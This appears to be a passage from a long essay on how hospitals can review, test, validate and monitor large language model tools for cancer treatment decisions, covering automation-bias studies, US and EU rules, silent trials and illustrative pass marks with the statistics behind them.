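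Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier experiment, without an LLM, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A good model would build the same trust over months of use, so reviewers may be least alert when it makes a rare error.

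Doubt is also not enough to stop clinicians from accepting errors. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted the wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. Showing the model's reasoning does not reliably help either. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that physicians who had received a misleading answer did not recover when they could read the model's reasoning.

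Some errors come from the opposite habit. Medical Economics reports that doctors tend to override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate, and that highly trained experts do this most. This could explain the results for Cui's attending physicians. The remedies for the two habits conflict, because a warning that makes doctors more suspicious lowers *m* and probably raises *r*.

A warning that appears only on doubtful cases would avoid this. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomized trial with 72 physicians trained in AI and ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on the ratings of three other LLMs. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95%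 confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Comparing answers from several models is the most promising remedy so far, but it depends on the other models not making the same error. Lin and colleagues found that models can agree and still be wrong about OncoKB's evidence levels. For rare alterations, a shared mistake could produce a green light, so a hospital would do better to base the warning on whether a curated database contains the exact alteration.

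### A tumor board that decided first

*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, the German study of 17 head and neck cancer patients, describes clinician review in a working hospital. The specialists discussed each case as usual and agreed on a recommendation before seeing the output of two small local models, because the ethics committee did not want the models to steer the board. They could then change the recommendation only if a model had raised something they had overlooked or misjudged. This happened once, with the unchecked finding on a scan.

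Individual members also rated the output, calling it potentially hazardous in 27% of ratings for gemma-3-12b and 17% for gpt-oss-20b. Some mistakes were easy for these specialists to see, such as when the models sometimes ignored earlier radiotherapy recorded in the file or mistook a diagnostic biopsy for surgery to remove the tumor. But members disagreed widely about the quality of some answers, so a single doctor might have accepted an answer that a colleague would have rejected.

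Preparing a case took about 15 minutes, including the time to run both models. A doctor already checks every submission before the meeting, so the researchers count only a few of these minutes as extra. Discussing the output took a few more minutes, and three minutes of a meeting with 11 specialists uses 33 minutes of their combined time. The models' answers were also much longer than the board's, with a median of 256 words for gemma-3-12b and 20 for the board.

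Deciding before seeing the model's answer protects the board from the model's errors, but it saves no work, because the specialists have already done everything the model was supposed to help with. The protection may also be insufficient, since Chanda's physicians answered first too and still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers. The restriction on when the board could change its mind probably matters as much as deciding first.

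Review is easier when the model points to something a person can quickly confirm, such as a missing test. *Generative AI and Language Models in Human Genetics and Health* (Pinchevsky Itan and Itan, 2026) recommends narrow tools that link to their sources, starting with low-risk tasks such as listing alterations that need another look because new evidence has appeared.

### Rules that rely on review

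In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must serve health care professionals, must not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic devices, and must let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation instead of relying primarily on the software. Ferber's agent would not qualify, since it interprets scans and microscope slides. A model that summarizes CIViC entries and links to them has a better chance than one that answers from memory, which provides no basis to review.

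In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption, and it now also tolerates software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That could suit T315I, for which a short list of alternatives might be artificial. But the test is whether a professional *can* review the basis for a recommendation, not how often reviewers catch errors. Users of Chanda's system missed two thirds of its errors even though it displayed its sources.

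European law has no such exemption for treatment advice that a doctor can check. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that informs treatment decisions generally needs an assessment by an outside body. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (İlgen, Tolias and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act also treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs such an assessment. Its provider must then manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it.

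The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2, 2028, so a hospital should confirm which date is in force before it signs a contract. İlgen and colleagues place accountability for decisions with the health professionals and institutions that use the system.

In 2025 the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) published guidance on LLMs in clinical practice that distinguishes tools for patients, tools for professionals and systems that run in the background of a hospital. Under the guidance, tools for professionals need formal validation, transparency about their limits and a human explicitly accountable for the decision. Tools for patients should supplement care under supervision and give patients a way to reach a clinician.

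Neither the laws nor ESMO's guidance specifies what share of errors reviewers must catch. Making a doctor accountable for mistakes does not make the doctor more likely to notice them.

### Patients without a reviewer

Many people consult a model without a clinician involved. *Patients With Cancer Are Building AI Tools to Provide Second Opinions* (Flinn, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week. In a March 2026 poll, about one in five people who used AI for health information said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason.

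Patients and relatives also build tools and share them for free. Some explain laboratory results or track appointments. One, OpenOncology, ranks drugs by the patient's genetic findings and assembles the evidence for an oncologist to review. The FDA has cleared none of them. The exemption for reviewable software does not cover tools meant for patients, although developers generally present theirs as a basis for discussion with the care team.

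A patient needs a prescription to buy osimertinib, so a doctor still reviews the most dangerous suggestions. But a patient can stop a drug, delay chemotherapy or skip an appointment without anyone reviewing the decision, so only the patient can catch an error in that advice. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test of Gemini and Grok on 20 scenarios of suspected oral cancer. Both gave the right advice about seeing a professional in at least 90% of answers, but Gemini failed to recommend an examination in two high-risk scenarios. A patient who followed those answers would not see a clinician who could correct them.

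Sometimes a patient catches the doctor's error. Joel Granoff, a health care consultant in Texas, had a biopsy that did not confirm cancer, and his doctor suggested waiting. He gave his scans and reports to ChatGPT, whose response was that the biopsy had missed the suspicious area, and he does have prostate cancer. His case doesn't show how often such answers are right, because patients misled by a model are less likely to appear in an article. It does suggest that patients can sensibly use a model's output to raise questions with a doctor. The doctor then has to check, within an ordinary appointment, the output of a tool that the hospital has never tested.

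## Turning requirements into tests before deployment

A hospital can test the tools it buys, though doctors can do little about the untested tools that patients bring to appointments. Suppose a hospital's molecular tumor board discusses about 400 patients a year, eight at each weekly meeting, and wants an LLM to prepare the cases. Its staff could write the following specification and test the tool against it before any patient is affected. The pass marks and workload figures are illustrative, and a real hospital would set its own.

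### What the tool is for

Two days before each meeting, the tool reads the patient's sequencing report and health record and drafts a one-page summary. The page lists the patient's cancer, earlier treatments, performance status and tumor alterations. For each alteration, it shows the matching entries in a curated database, with their evidence levels and links. It also lists any important facts missing from the record.

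The users are the molecular pathologists and oncologists who now prepare the cases by hand. One of them checks and signs each summary before the board sees it. The tool must not recommend or rank treatments, fill an empty field with a guess, answer general questions or change the health record. Doctors outside the board may not use it, because the hospital will test it only with specialist readers.

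The worst plausible error is a summary for the leukemia patient that lists imatinib with a high evidence level and leaves out the T315I mutation. The board may then prescribe a drug that cannot work. A summary that records no earlier EGFR inhibitor for the lung cancer patient, whose cancer progressed on osimertinib last spring, could do similar harm. An invented drug name is less dangerous because the pharmacy would have nothing to dispense.

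| Requirement | Measure | Test set | Pass mark (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact alteration | Entries that concern the patient's own alteration | 300 alterations, including lookalikes such as T315I and T315A and some that the database lacks | No entry about another alteration shown as a match |
| Resistance | Drugs listed as options without a resistance warning | 300 resistance cases and 300 controls with the same genes and evidence levels | None of the resistance cases, and at least 270 controls |
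| Missing facts | Blank fields that the summary names, and needless requests | 100 past cases in three versions: complete, without a decisive fact, without an irrelevant one | All 100 decisive gaps named, and at most 5 needless requests |
| Citations | Links that open, and claims that the linked text supports | 300 claims from 60 summaries | Every link opens, at least 294 claims supported, none contradicted |
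| Age of the source | Days since the release of the database version in use | Every summary, plus 20 recent changes to entries | At most 30 days, and all 20 changes appear |
| Repeat runs | Cases with the same alterations, entries and warnings each time | 100 past cases, five runs each on different days | At least 95 cases identical, and every resistance warning in all five runs |
| Patient fields | Accuracy of each field separately | 200 past records | At least 198 correct for alterations, earlier drugs and progression, and 190 for other fields |
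| Rare cancers | All of the above, scored separately | At least 60 patients with rare cancers | The same percentages |

The limit is 30 days because the knowledge changes quickly. OncoKB added 23 treatments at its top two levels during 2025, so a copy six months old would lack about a dozen. Even with a recent copy, the model may give an outdated answer from its training. The 20 recent changes, such as the higher grade for ERBB2 in small bowel cancer, test whether it does.

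### How many cases show that an error is rare

The earlier formula for the chance of a clean test on *n* independent cases, (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the highest error rate that such a test leaves plausible. At 95% confidence, that is the value of *p* for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If a system makes no errors in 300 resistance cases, the upper bound on its error rate is therefore about 1%.

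If 3% of the hospital's patients have an alteration that makes a likely drug fail, finding 300 such cases among them would take 300 / 0.03 = 10,000 patients, or 25 years of meetings. The hospital therefore needs a test set enriched with resistance cases that staff collect from databases and other hospitals.

Ashrafi and Daneshjou released their test with its prompts and code, so a hospital can start from it at no cost. Of its 312 resistance cases from CIViC, only 169 have better than laboratory evidence, and OncoKB confirms only 41. Someone with the right training must therefore read the entries before the hospital uses them as an answer key. The release also includes the 949 entries that the researchers' filter flagged, each with the rule that flagged it. A hospital can use some of these as controls, such as ponatinib for T315I, which the tool should not warn against.

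The cases are also less independent than the formula assumes. CIViC's cases cover only 28 genes, and a model that is wrong about one KIT alteration is probably wrong about others. If a test has *m* cases per gene and errors within a gene have a correlation of ρ, the cases are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 300 cases, ten per gene and ρ = 0.2, that is 300 / 2.8 ≈ 107 cases, and a clean test puts the upper bound at 2.8% instead of 1%. Adding more genes helps more than adding more cases from the same genes.

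A good tool can also fail a test that allows no errors. The next table gives the number of independent cases needed to show an error rate under 1%, and the chance that a tool with a true error rate of 0.3% would pass.

| Errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance that the good tool passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 41% |
| 1 | 473 | 59% |
| 2 | 628 | 71% |

The hospital has to choose a row before the test. If staff see one error in 299 cases and then add 174 more cases so that the tool can still pass, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

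The zero-error standard is hard to meet, even for a tool that looks things up. When Ashrafi and Daneshjou gave seven models the correct CIViC statement, the best still strongly recommended about one of the 312 drugs it should have rejected, so none would have passed. Some of these failures may be due to errors in CIViC, so an oncologist who does not know which tool is being tested should review each one using rules written in advance.

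A test set enriched with resistance cases shows how often the tool misses resistance, but it overstates how often the tool's warnings are right. Suppose the tool catches every resistance case and wrongly warns about 2% of the others. In a set of 300 resistance cases and 300 controls, 300 of its 306 warnings are right (98%). Among 10,000 ordinary patients, 300 of whom have resistance, it gives 300 right warnings and 194 wrong ones, so only 61% are right. Specialists who keep seeing false warnings may stop reading the warnings at all. The hospital therefore also needs to test the tool on a run of consecutive cases from its own board, which McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) recommend in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* to capture the real range of patients.

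McKinney and colleagues also warn that public test sets can end up in a model's training data, so the hospital should keep some of its cases private. It should also add cases that earlier models got wrong, because a test set without them could make every tool look safe. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models, and each of the 15 riskiest questions led more than half of them to make a high-risk error.

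### Repeat runs, patient fields and rare cancers

Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) show why the specification includes repeat runs. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, they gave GPT-5.4 Thinking 30 patients' cases three times each, on different days, along with the relevant German, European and American guidelines. All three runs agreed in only 61 of the 90 combinations of patient and guideline (68%).

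Majority voting did not solve the problem. Judged against the German guidelines, 23 of the 90 single answers (26%) and 9 of the 30 majority answers (30%) were wrong in some respect. Voting also hides disagreement between runs. A hospital does better to show it, so that the specialist knows what to check.

The study also shows that the choice of patients matters. The majority answer matched the guideline for all 10 patients with stage I cancer but for neither of the 2 with stage IV. Two patients are too few to prove much, but molecular boards mostly see advanced cancers, so testing this tool on early cancers would give them almost no useful information about it.

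For the patient fields, two people should read each record. Staff can then score both the tool and one reader against the other reader, as in the first pillar of Flatiron's VALID framework. The pass marks are high because errors add up across fields. If five fields are each 98% correct, about one page in ten contains a mistake. To get 95% of pages fully right, each field must be about 99% correct. A test on 200 records cannot prove that, because 198 correct answers are consistent with a true accuracy of roughly 96% to just under 100%.

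"Equal performance on rare cancers" is a poor requirement if it means only that a test found no significant difference, because a tool could easily pass when the test group is small. Reliably detecting a drop from 95% to 90% takes about 430 patients in each group, and a test with about 70 in each would reliably detect only drops of about 15 points or more. The specification therefore holds rare cancers to the same percentages as common ones, and staff should collect extra rare-cancer cases from other hospitals. McKinney and colleagues recommend planning similar comparisons by age, sex, race and ethnicity.

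### Scoring a whole summary with a patient-specific rubric

A summary can pass the tests above and still leave out something the board needed. A list of what each patient's summary must contain can detect such omissions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a large set of these lists for nasopharyngeal cancer, a cancer of the upper throat, in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*.

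One study used the records of 405 patients at two Chinese hospitals to select 941 decision points, from the first tests to follow-up after treatment. At each point, the model being tested received only the information doctors had at the time. Three specialists wrote reusable templates, each stating a clinical requirement, when it applied, and the patient facts needed to make it specific. The team used a model to help fill in the templates for each patient, and the specialists reviewed the results. This produced 17,688 criteria, about 19 per decision point, each of which a grader can check separately.

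For most criteria, an LLM acting as judge decided whether the answer met the criterion, met it partly, omitted it or got it wrong. The score was

score = 100 × (met + 0.5 × partly met − 0.5 × wrong) / number of criteria

with a minimum of zero. For the leukemia patient, a hospital's criteria might include naming T315I, showing the evidence that imatinib fails and that ponatinib works, and stating whether the record mentions heart disease, which matters for ponatinib's side effects.

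Across the 30 models tested, average scores for decisions ranged from 57 to 95 for diagnosis but only from 9 to 56 for staging (working out how far the cancer has spread). In staging, the models got 48% of the decision criteria wrong and omitted 3%, whereas in treatment they got 3% wrong and omitted 19%. A specialist who checks a treatment plan only for incorrect statements would therefore miss most of its problems, because most are omissions.

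Averages hid serious failures. One open model, Qwen3.6-27B, averaged 95 out of 100 for safety in treatment decisions but broke at least one safety criterion for 27% of the patients. The formula has a similar weakness, because a summary for the leukemia patient that met nine of ten criteria and got only the drug wrong would score 85. The hospital should therefore mark a few criteria as critical, fail any summary that gets one of them wrong, and count the patients affected.

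The wording of the request also affected the results. When the researchers replaced a specific question with a general one, decision scores fell for all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points. A detailed checklist raised scores for 28 models, by a median of 2.2 points, but 28 models also made more claims that the record did not support. The hospital's tool fills in a fixed form, so the test should check for invented entries in fields that ought to be blank.

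The judge agreed with three physicians on 80% of the criteria, and the physicians agreed with each other on 84%. This check covered only 12 cases, but it suggests that a hospital can let a model grade routine criteria while people grade the critical ones. McKinney and colleagues advise choosing a judge from a different model family than the tool, because models can favor their own family's output. The study's method would carry over to precision oncology, but its scores do not, since doctors treat nasopharyngeal cancer mainly with radiotherapy and rarely by genotype.

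### Different uses need different pass marks

The pass mark for resistance depends on how many errors the readers catch. Rearranging the formula for errors that reach patients gives

highest acceptable error rate = tolerated rate of uncaught errors / share of errors that reviewers miss

The hospital sees about 12 patients a year with a resistance alteration, so tolerating one uncaught error per 200 of them would mean one wrong drug in roughly 17 years. The shares in the second column are guesses, except in the third row, which uses the dermatology result of Chanda and colleagues.

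| Use | Errors that reviewers miss | Highest acceptable error rate | Cases needed with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature finder, specialists read the papers | 10% | 5% | 60 |
| Case preparation, specialists check the page | 50% | 1% | 300 |
| Treatment recommendation, a doctor reviews it | 66% | 0.76% | about 400 |
| Treatment recommendation, nobody can check it | 100% | 0.5% | 600 |

A literature finder makes an error when its list omits the decisive paper on resistance. Its other requirements can be looser. Nine out of ten papers may be irrelevant, since a specialist can dismiss them in a few minutes. The list may vary between runs as long as it always includes the decisive paper, and the tool needs only the diagnosis and the alteration from the patient's record.

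A tool that recommends treatment needs stricter pass marks, and its test should cover every field that could change the choice of drug, including performance status and other illnesses. Its score on the matched controls is also a safety measure, because a false warning could deny a patient a drug that works. The hospital should also compare the tool with the care patients would otherwise receive. If a hospital tests a tool for case preparation and its doctors start asking the tool for recommendations, the earlier results no longer apply.

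If a company sells the tool to 100 such hospitals, the tolerated rate would produce about six wrong drugs a year across them, so the company should test far more cases than any one hospital can.

### What a test report should contain

Before running its own tests, the hospital will read the seller's. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) provide a checklist for such reports in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, of which 14 and 32 apply to every kind of study. These are the most useful to a hospital:

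- the model's name, its version and the date its training ended
- the date of the test, if the model runs on a company's servers
- the prompts, and the data that the developers used to write them
- how the study handled missing data
- who judged the answers, and how often the judges agreed
- the intended user, and how much a person oversees the tool
- what should happen when the input is poor or unavailable
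- the results after any update of the model

Published studies often lack these details. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* checked 23 studies of LLMs in kidney medicine against the checklist and found that many omitted the prompts or the model setup. A hospital cannot repeat a test without the prompt, and the rubric study shows how much scores can change when the wording does.

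Gallifant and colleagues state that the checklist neither prescribes how to test a model nor measures a study's quality. A company could complete every item for a test on ten invented patients. The hospital should use the checklist to ask for missing information, then judge the quality of the test. It should also write its own report in the same form, so that staff who replace the tool in two years can repeat the test.

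### Running the tool silently beside the board

A tool that passes on past cases may still fail on live ones. In a silent trial, the tool processes current patients' data, but clinicians do not see its output. *The silent trial* describes one for an older kind of AI that detects blockages in scans of infants' kidneys. On past scans, the model scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On new patients, its score fell to 0.50. The developers found that the patients' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format all differed from the earlier data. After they corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91.

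A change of format could harm the hospital's tool in the same way. If the sequencing laboratory moves the alterations into a new table in its report, the tool might read the gene but miss the specific alteration.

The tool would draft a summary for every patient over 13 weekly meetings, while the specialists prepared the same 104 cases by hand. Two reviewers would then compare the two versions. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which proposes a silent phase for heart medicine, suggests also measuring how often data are missing, how long the tool takes, and how often it is run on patients it does not support. Here, those would be patients whose alterations have no entry in the database.

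A silent trial cannot replace the enriched test set, because only about three of the 104 patients would have a resistance alteration. The trial also raises an ethical problem if the hidden page shows a danger that the board missed. One specialist outside the board should therefore read each page after the board has decided but before treatment starts, and call the board if necessary. This does not spoil the comparison, since the board's decision is already on record.

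A test that hides the tool's output from doctors may be easier to get approved than a trial that affects treatment. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British hospital that tested an X-ray tool this way. Because doctors did not see the output, the hospital's governance team could approve the work as a service evaluation.

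*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published from 2015 to 2025 but no formal guidelines for running them. Most reported technical scores, and far fewer checked the output against what was true of the patients. The hospital should do that check, since the tool and the hand-written page could agree because both repeat the same mistake from the record.

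The silent trial also cannot show how specialists behave once they rely on the page. Before launch, the hospital can give them past cases with planted errors, such as a missing T315I, and count how many errors they catch. If they miss 80% instead of the assumed 50%, the highest acceptable error rate falls from 1% to about 0.6%, and the resistance test needs about 480 cases without an error instead of 300.

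### Retesting, monitoring and stopping

The test results apply to one combination of model, prompt, search settings and database version. The hospital should record these together, and its contract should forbid the company from changing the model without notice. A newer model is not always better for a given task, as the liver cancer results for o3 and GPT-5.4 suggested.

When the model or the prompt changes, staff should rerun the whole test set and compare the two versions case by case. If the old version got 285 of 300 cases right and the new one gets 288, the new one may have fixed ten cases and broken seven. That difference could easily be due to chance, and one of the seven might involve T315I. Staff should read all seven before they switch.

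A new database release needs a smaller test, covering the entries that changed and about 50 fixed cases. Staff must avoid adjusting the prompt until the tool passes the same cases, because it would perform better on the test than on new patients. Keeping some cases for the final check only, and replacing them every year, reduces this problem.

Changes outside the tool can also be reasons to retest it. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons to reassess a tool: a major guideline update, new evidence, a change in the patient population, the passage of time and early signs of decline. The hospital could therefore retest at least once a year, even if nothing seems to have changed.

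Between retests, staff can check 20 random summaries a month against the records, or 100 fields at five per summary. If the accepted error rate is 2%, they should expect about two errors. A rule to stop at six or more errors would give a false alarm in about 1.5% of months, or roughly once every five years. If the true error rate rose to 8%, there would be about an 82% chance of reaching six errors in the first month. Errors tend to cluster in the same patients, so false alarms would be somewhat more common in practice.

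Some events should stop the tool at once, without any counting:

- a summary omits a resistance alteration that is in the sequencing report
- a summary shows evidence about a different alteration as a match
- the company changes the model without notice
- the database connection fails and the tool answers anyway

After the tool is stopped, the specialists prepare cases by hand until someone has found the cause and rerun the tests. They can do this only if they still know how and have the time, so the hospital should have them prepare a few cases by hand every month. Someone also needs the authority to stop the tool without waiting for a committee. *Checklist applying RAI principles to LLM in CDSS in Precision Oncology* calls for an audit trail and for monitoring against user requirements, but it sets no threshold for stopping. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) found limited evidence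 of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire clinical AI models.

### Can a small hospital do this?

One objection is that only a large cancer center could run all these tests. They would take about 150 hours if two people each spend 15 minutes on each of the 200 records (100 hours), a specialist spends three minutes on each of the 300 claims (15 hours), and the comparison in the silent trial takes 20 minutes per case (35 hours). This estimate doesn't include the time needed to clean the resistance cases.

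In Augsburg, ChatGPT cut preparation by about 20 minutes per case, not counting the time to check its citations. At that rate, a hospital with 400 cases a year would save about 133 hours annually and recover the time spent on testing in a little over a year. A hospital with 60 cases would save 20 hours annually and need more than seven years, by which time the model would be long out of date. The objection is therefore correct for small hospitals if each has to do all the testing alone.

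Most of the work does not need repeating at every hospital, though. Errors such as confusing T315I with T315A or missing a resistance entry depend on the tool and its database, so one organization can test for them and publish the results. Dullabh and colleagues suggest combining central testing by third parties with local oversight, modeled on the American rules for clinical laboratories. Gallifant and colleagues also call for investment in validation beyond large academic centers.

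Whether the tool can read a hospital's records depends on the hospital, as the kidney model's collapse shows. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, describe local evidence of performance, fairness and safety as a major gap in knowledge of medical AI. A small hospital could run the tool silently on 50 of its own cases. If the tool makes no serious error, the upper bound on its serious error rate is still about 6%, but 50 cases are enough to reveal if it cannot read the local laboratory's reports. Six hospitals that pooled their results would have 300 cases.

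Software can do some of the grading. *Demo* (Blondeel, Preston and colleagues, 2025) presents a Microsoft system that summarizes patients' histories for molecular tumor boards, along with TBFact, a method that uses a model to rate how complete and concise such summaries are. Hospitals can run TBFact on their own computers without sharing patient data, but someone still has to check a sample of its ratings.

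A small hospital can also choose a less demanding use, such as finding literature. In the earlier table, a literature finder needs only 60 clean resistance cases, and its mistakes are easier to notice. But this lower requirement applies only if specialists read the papers. A hospital with nobody qualified to grade 50 summaries also has nobody to check the tool's daily output, and it would do better to send its cases to a larger hospital's board.
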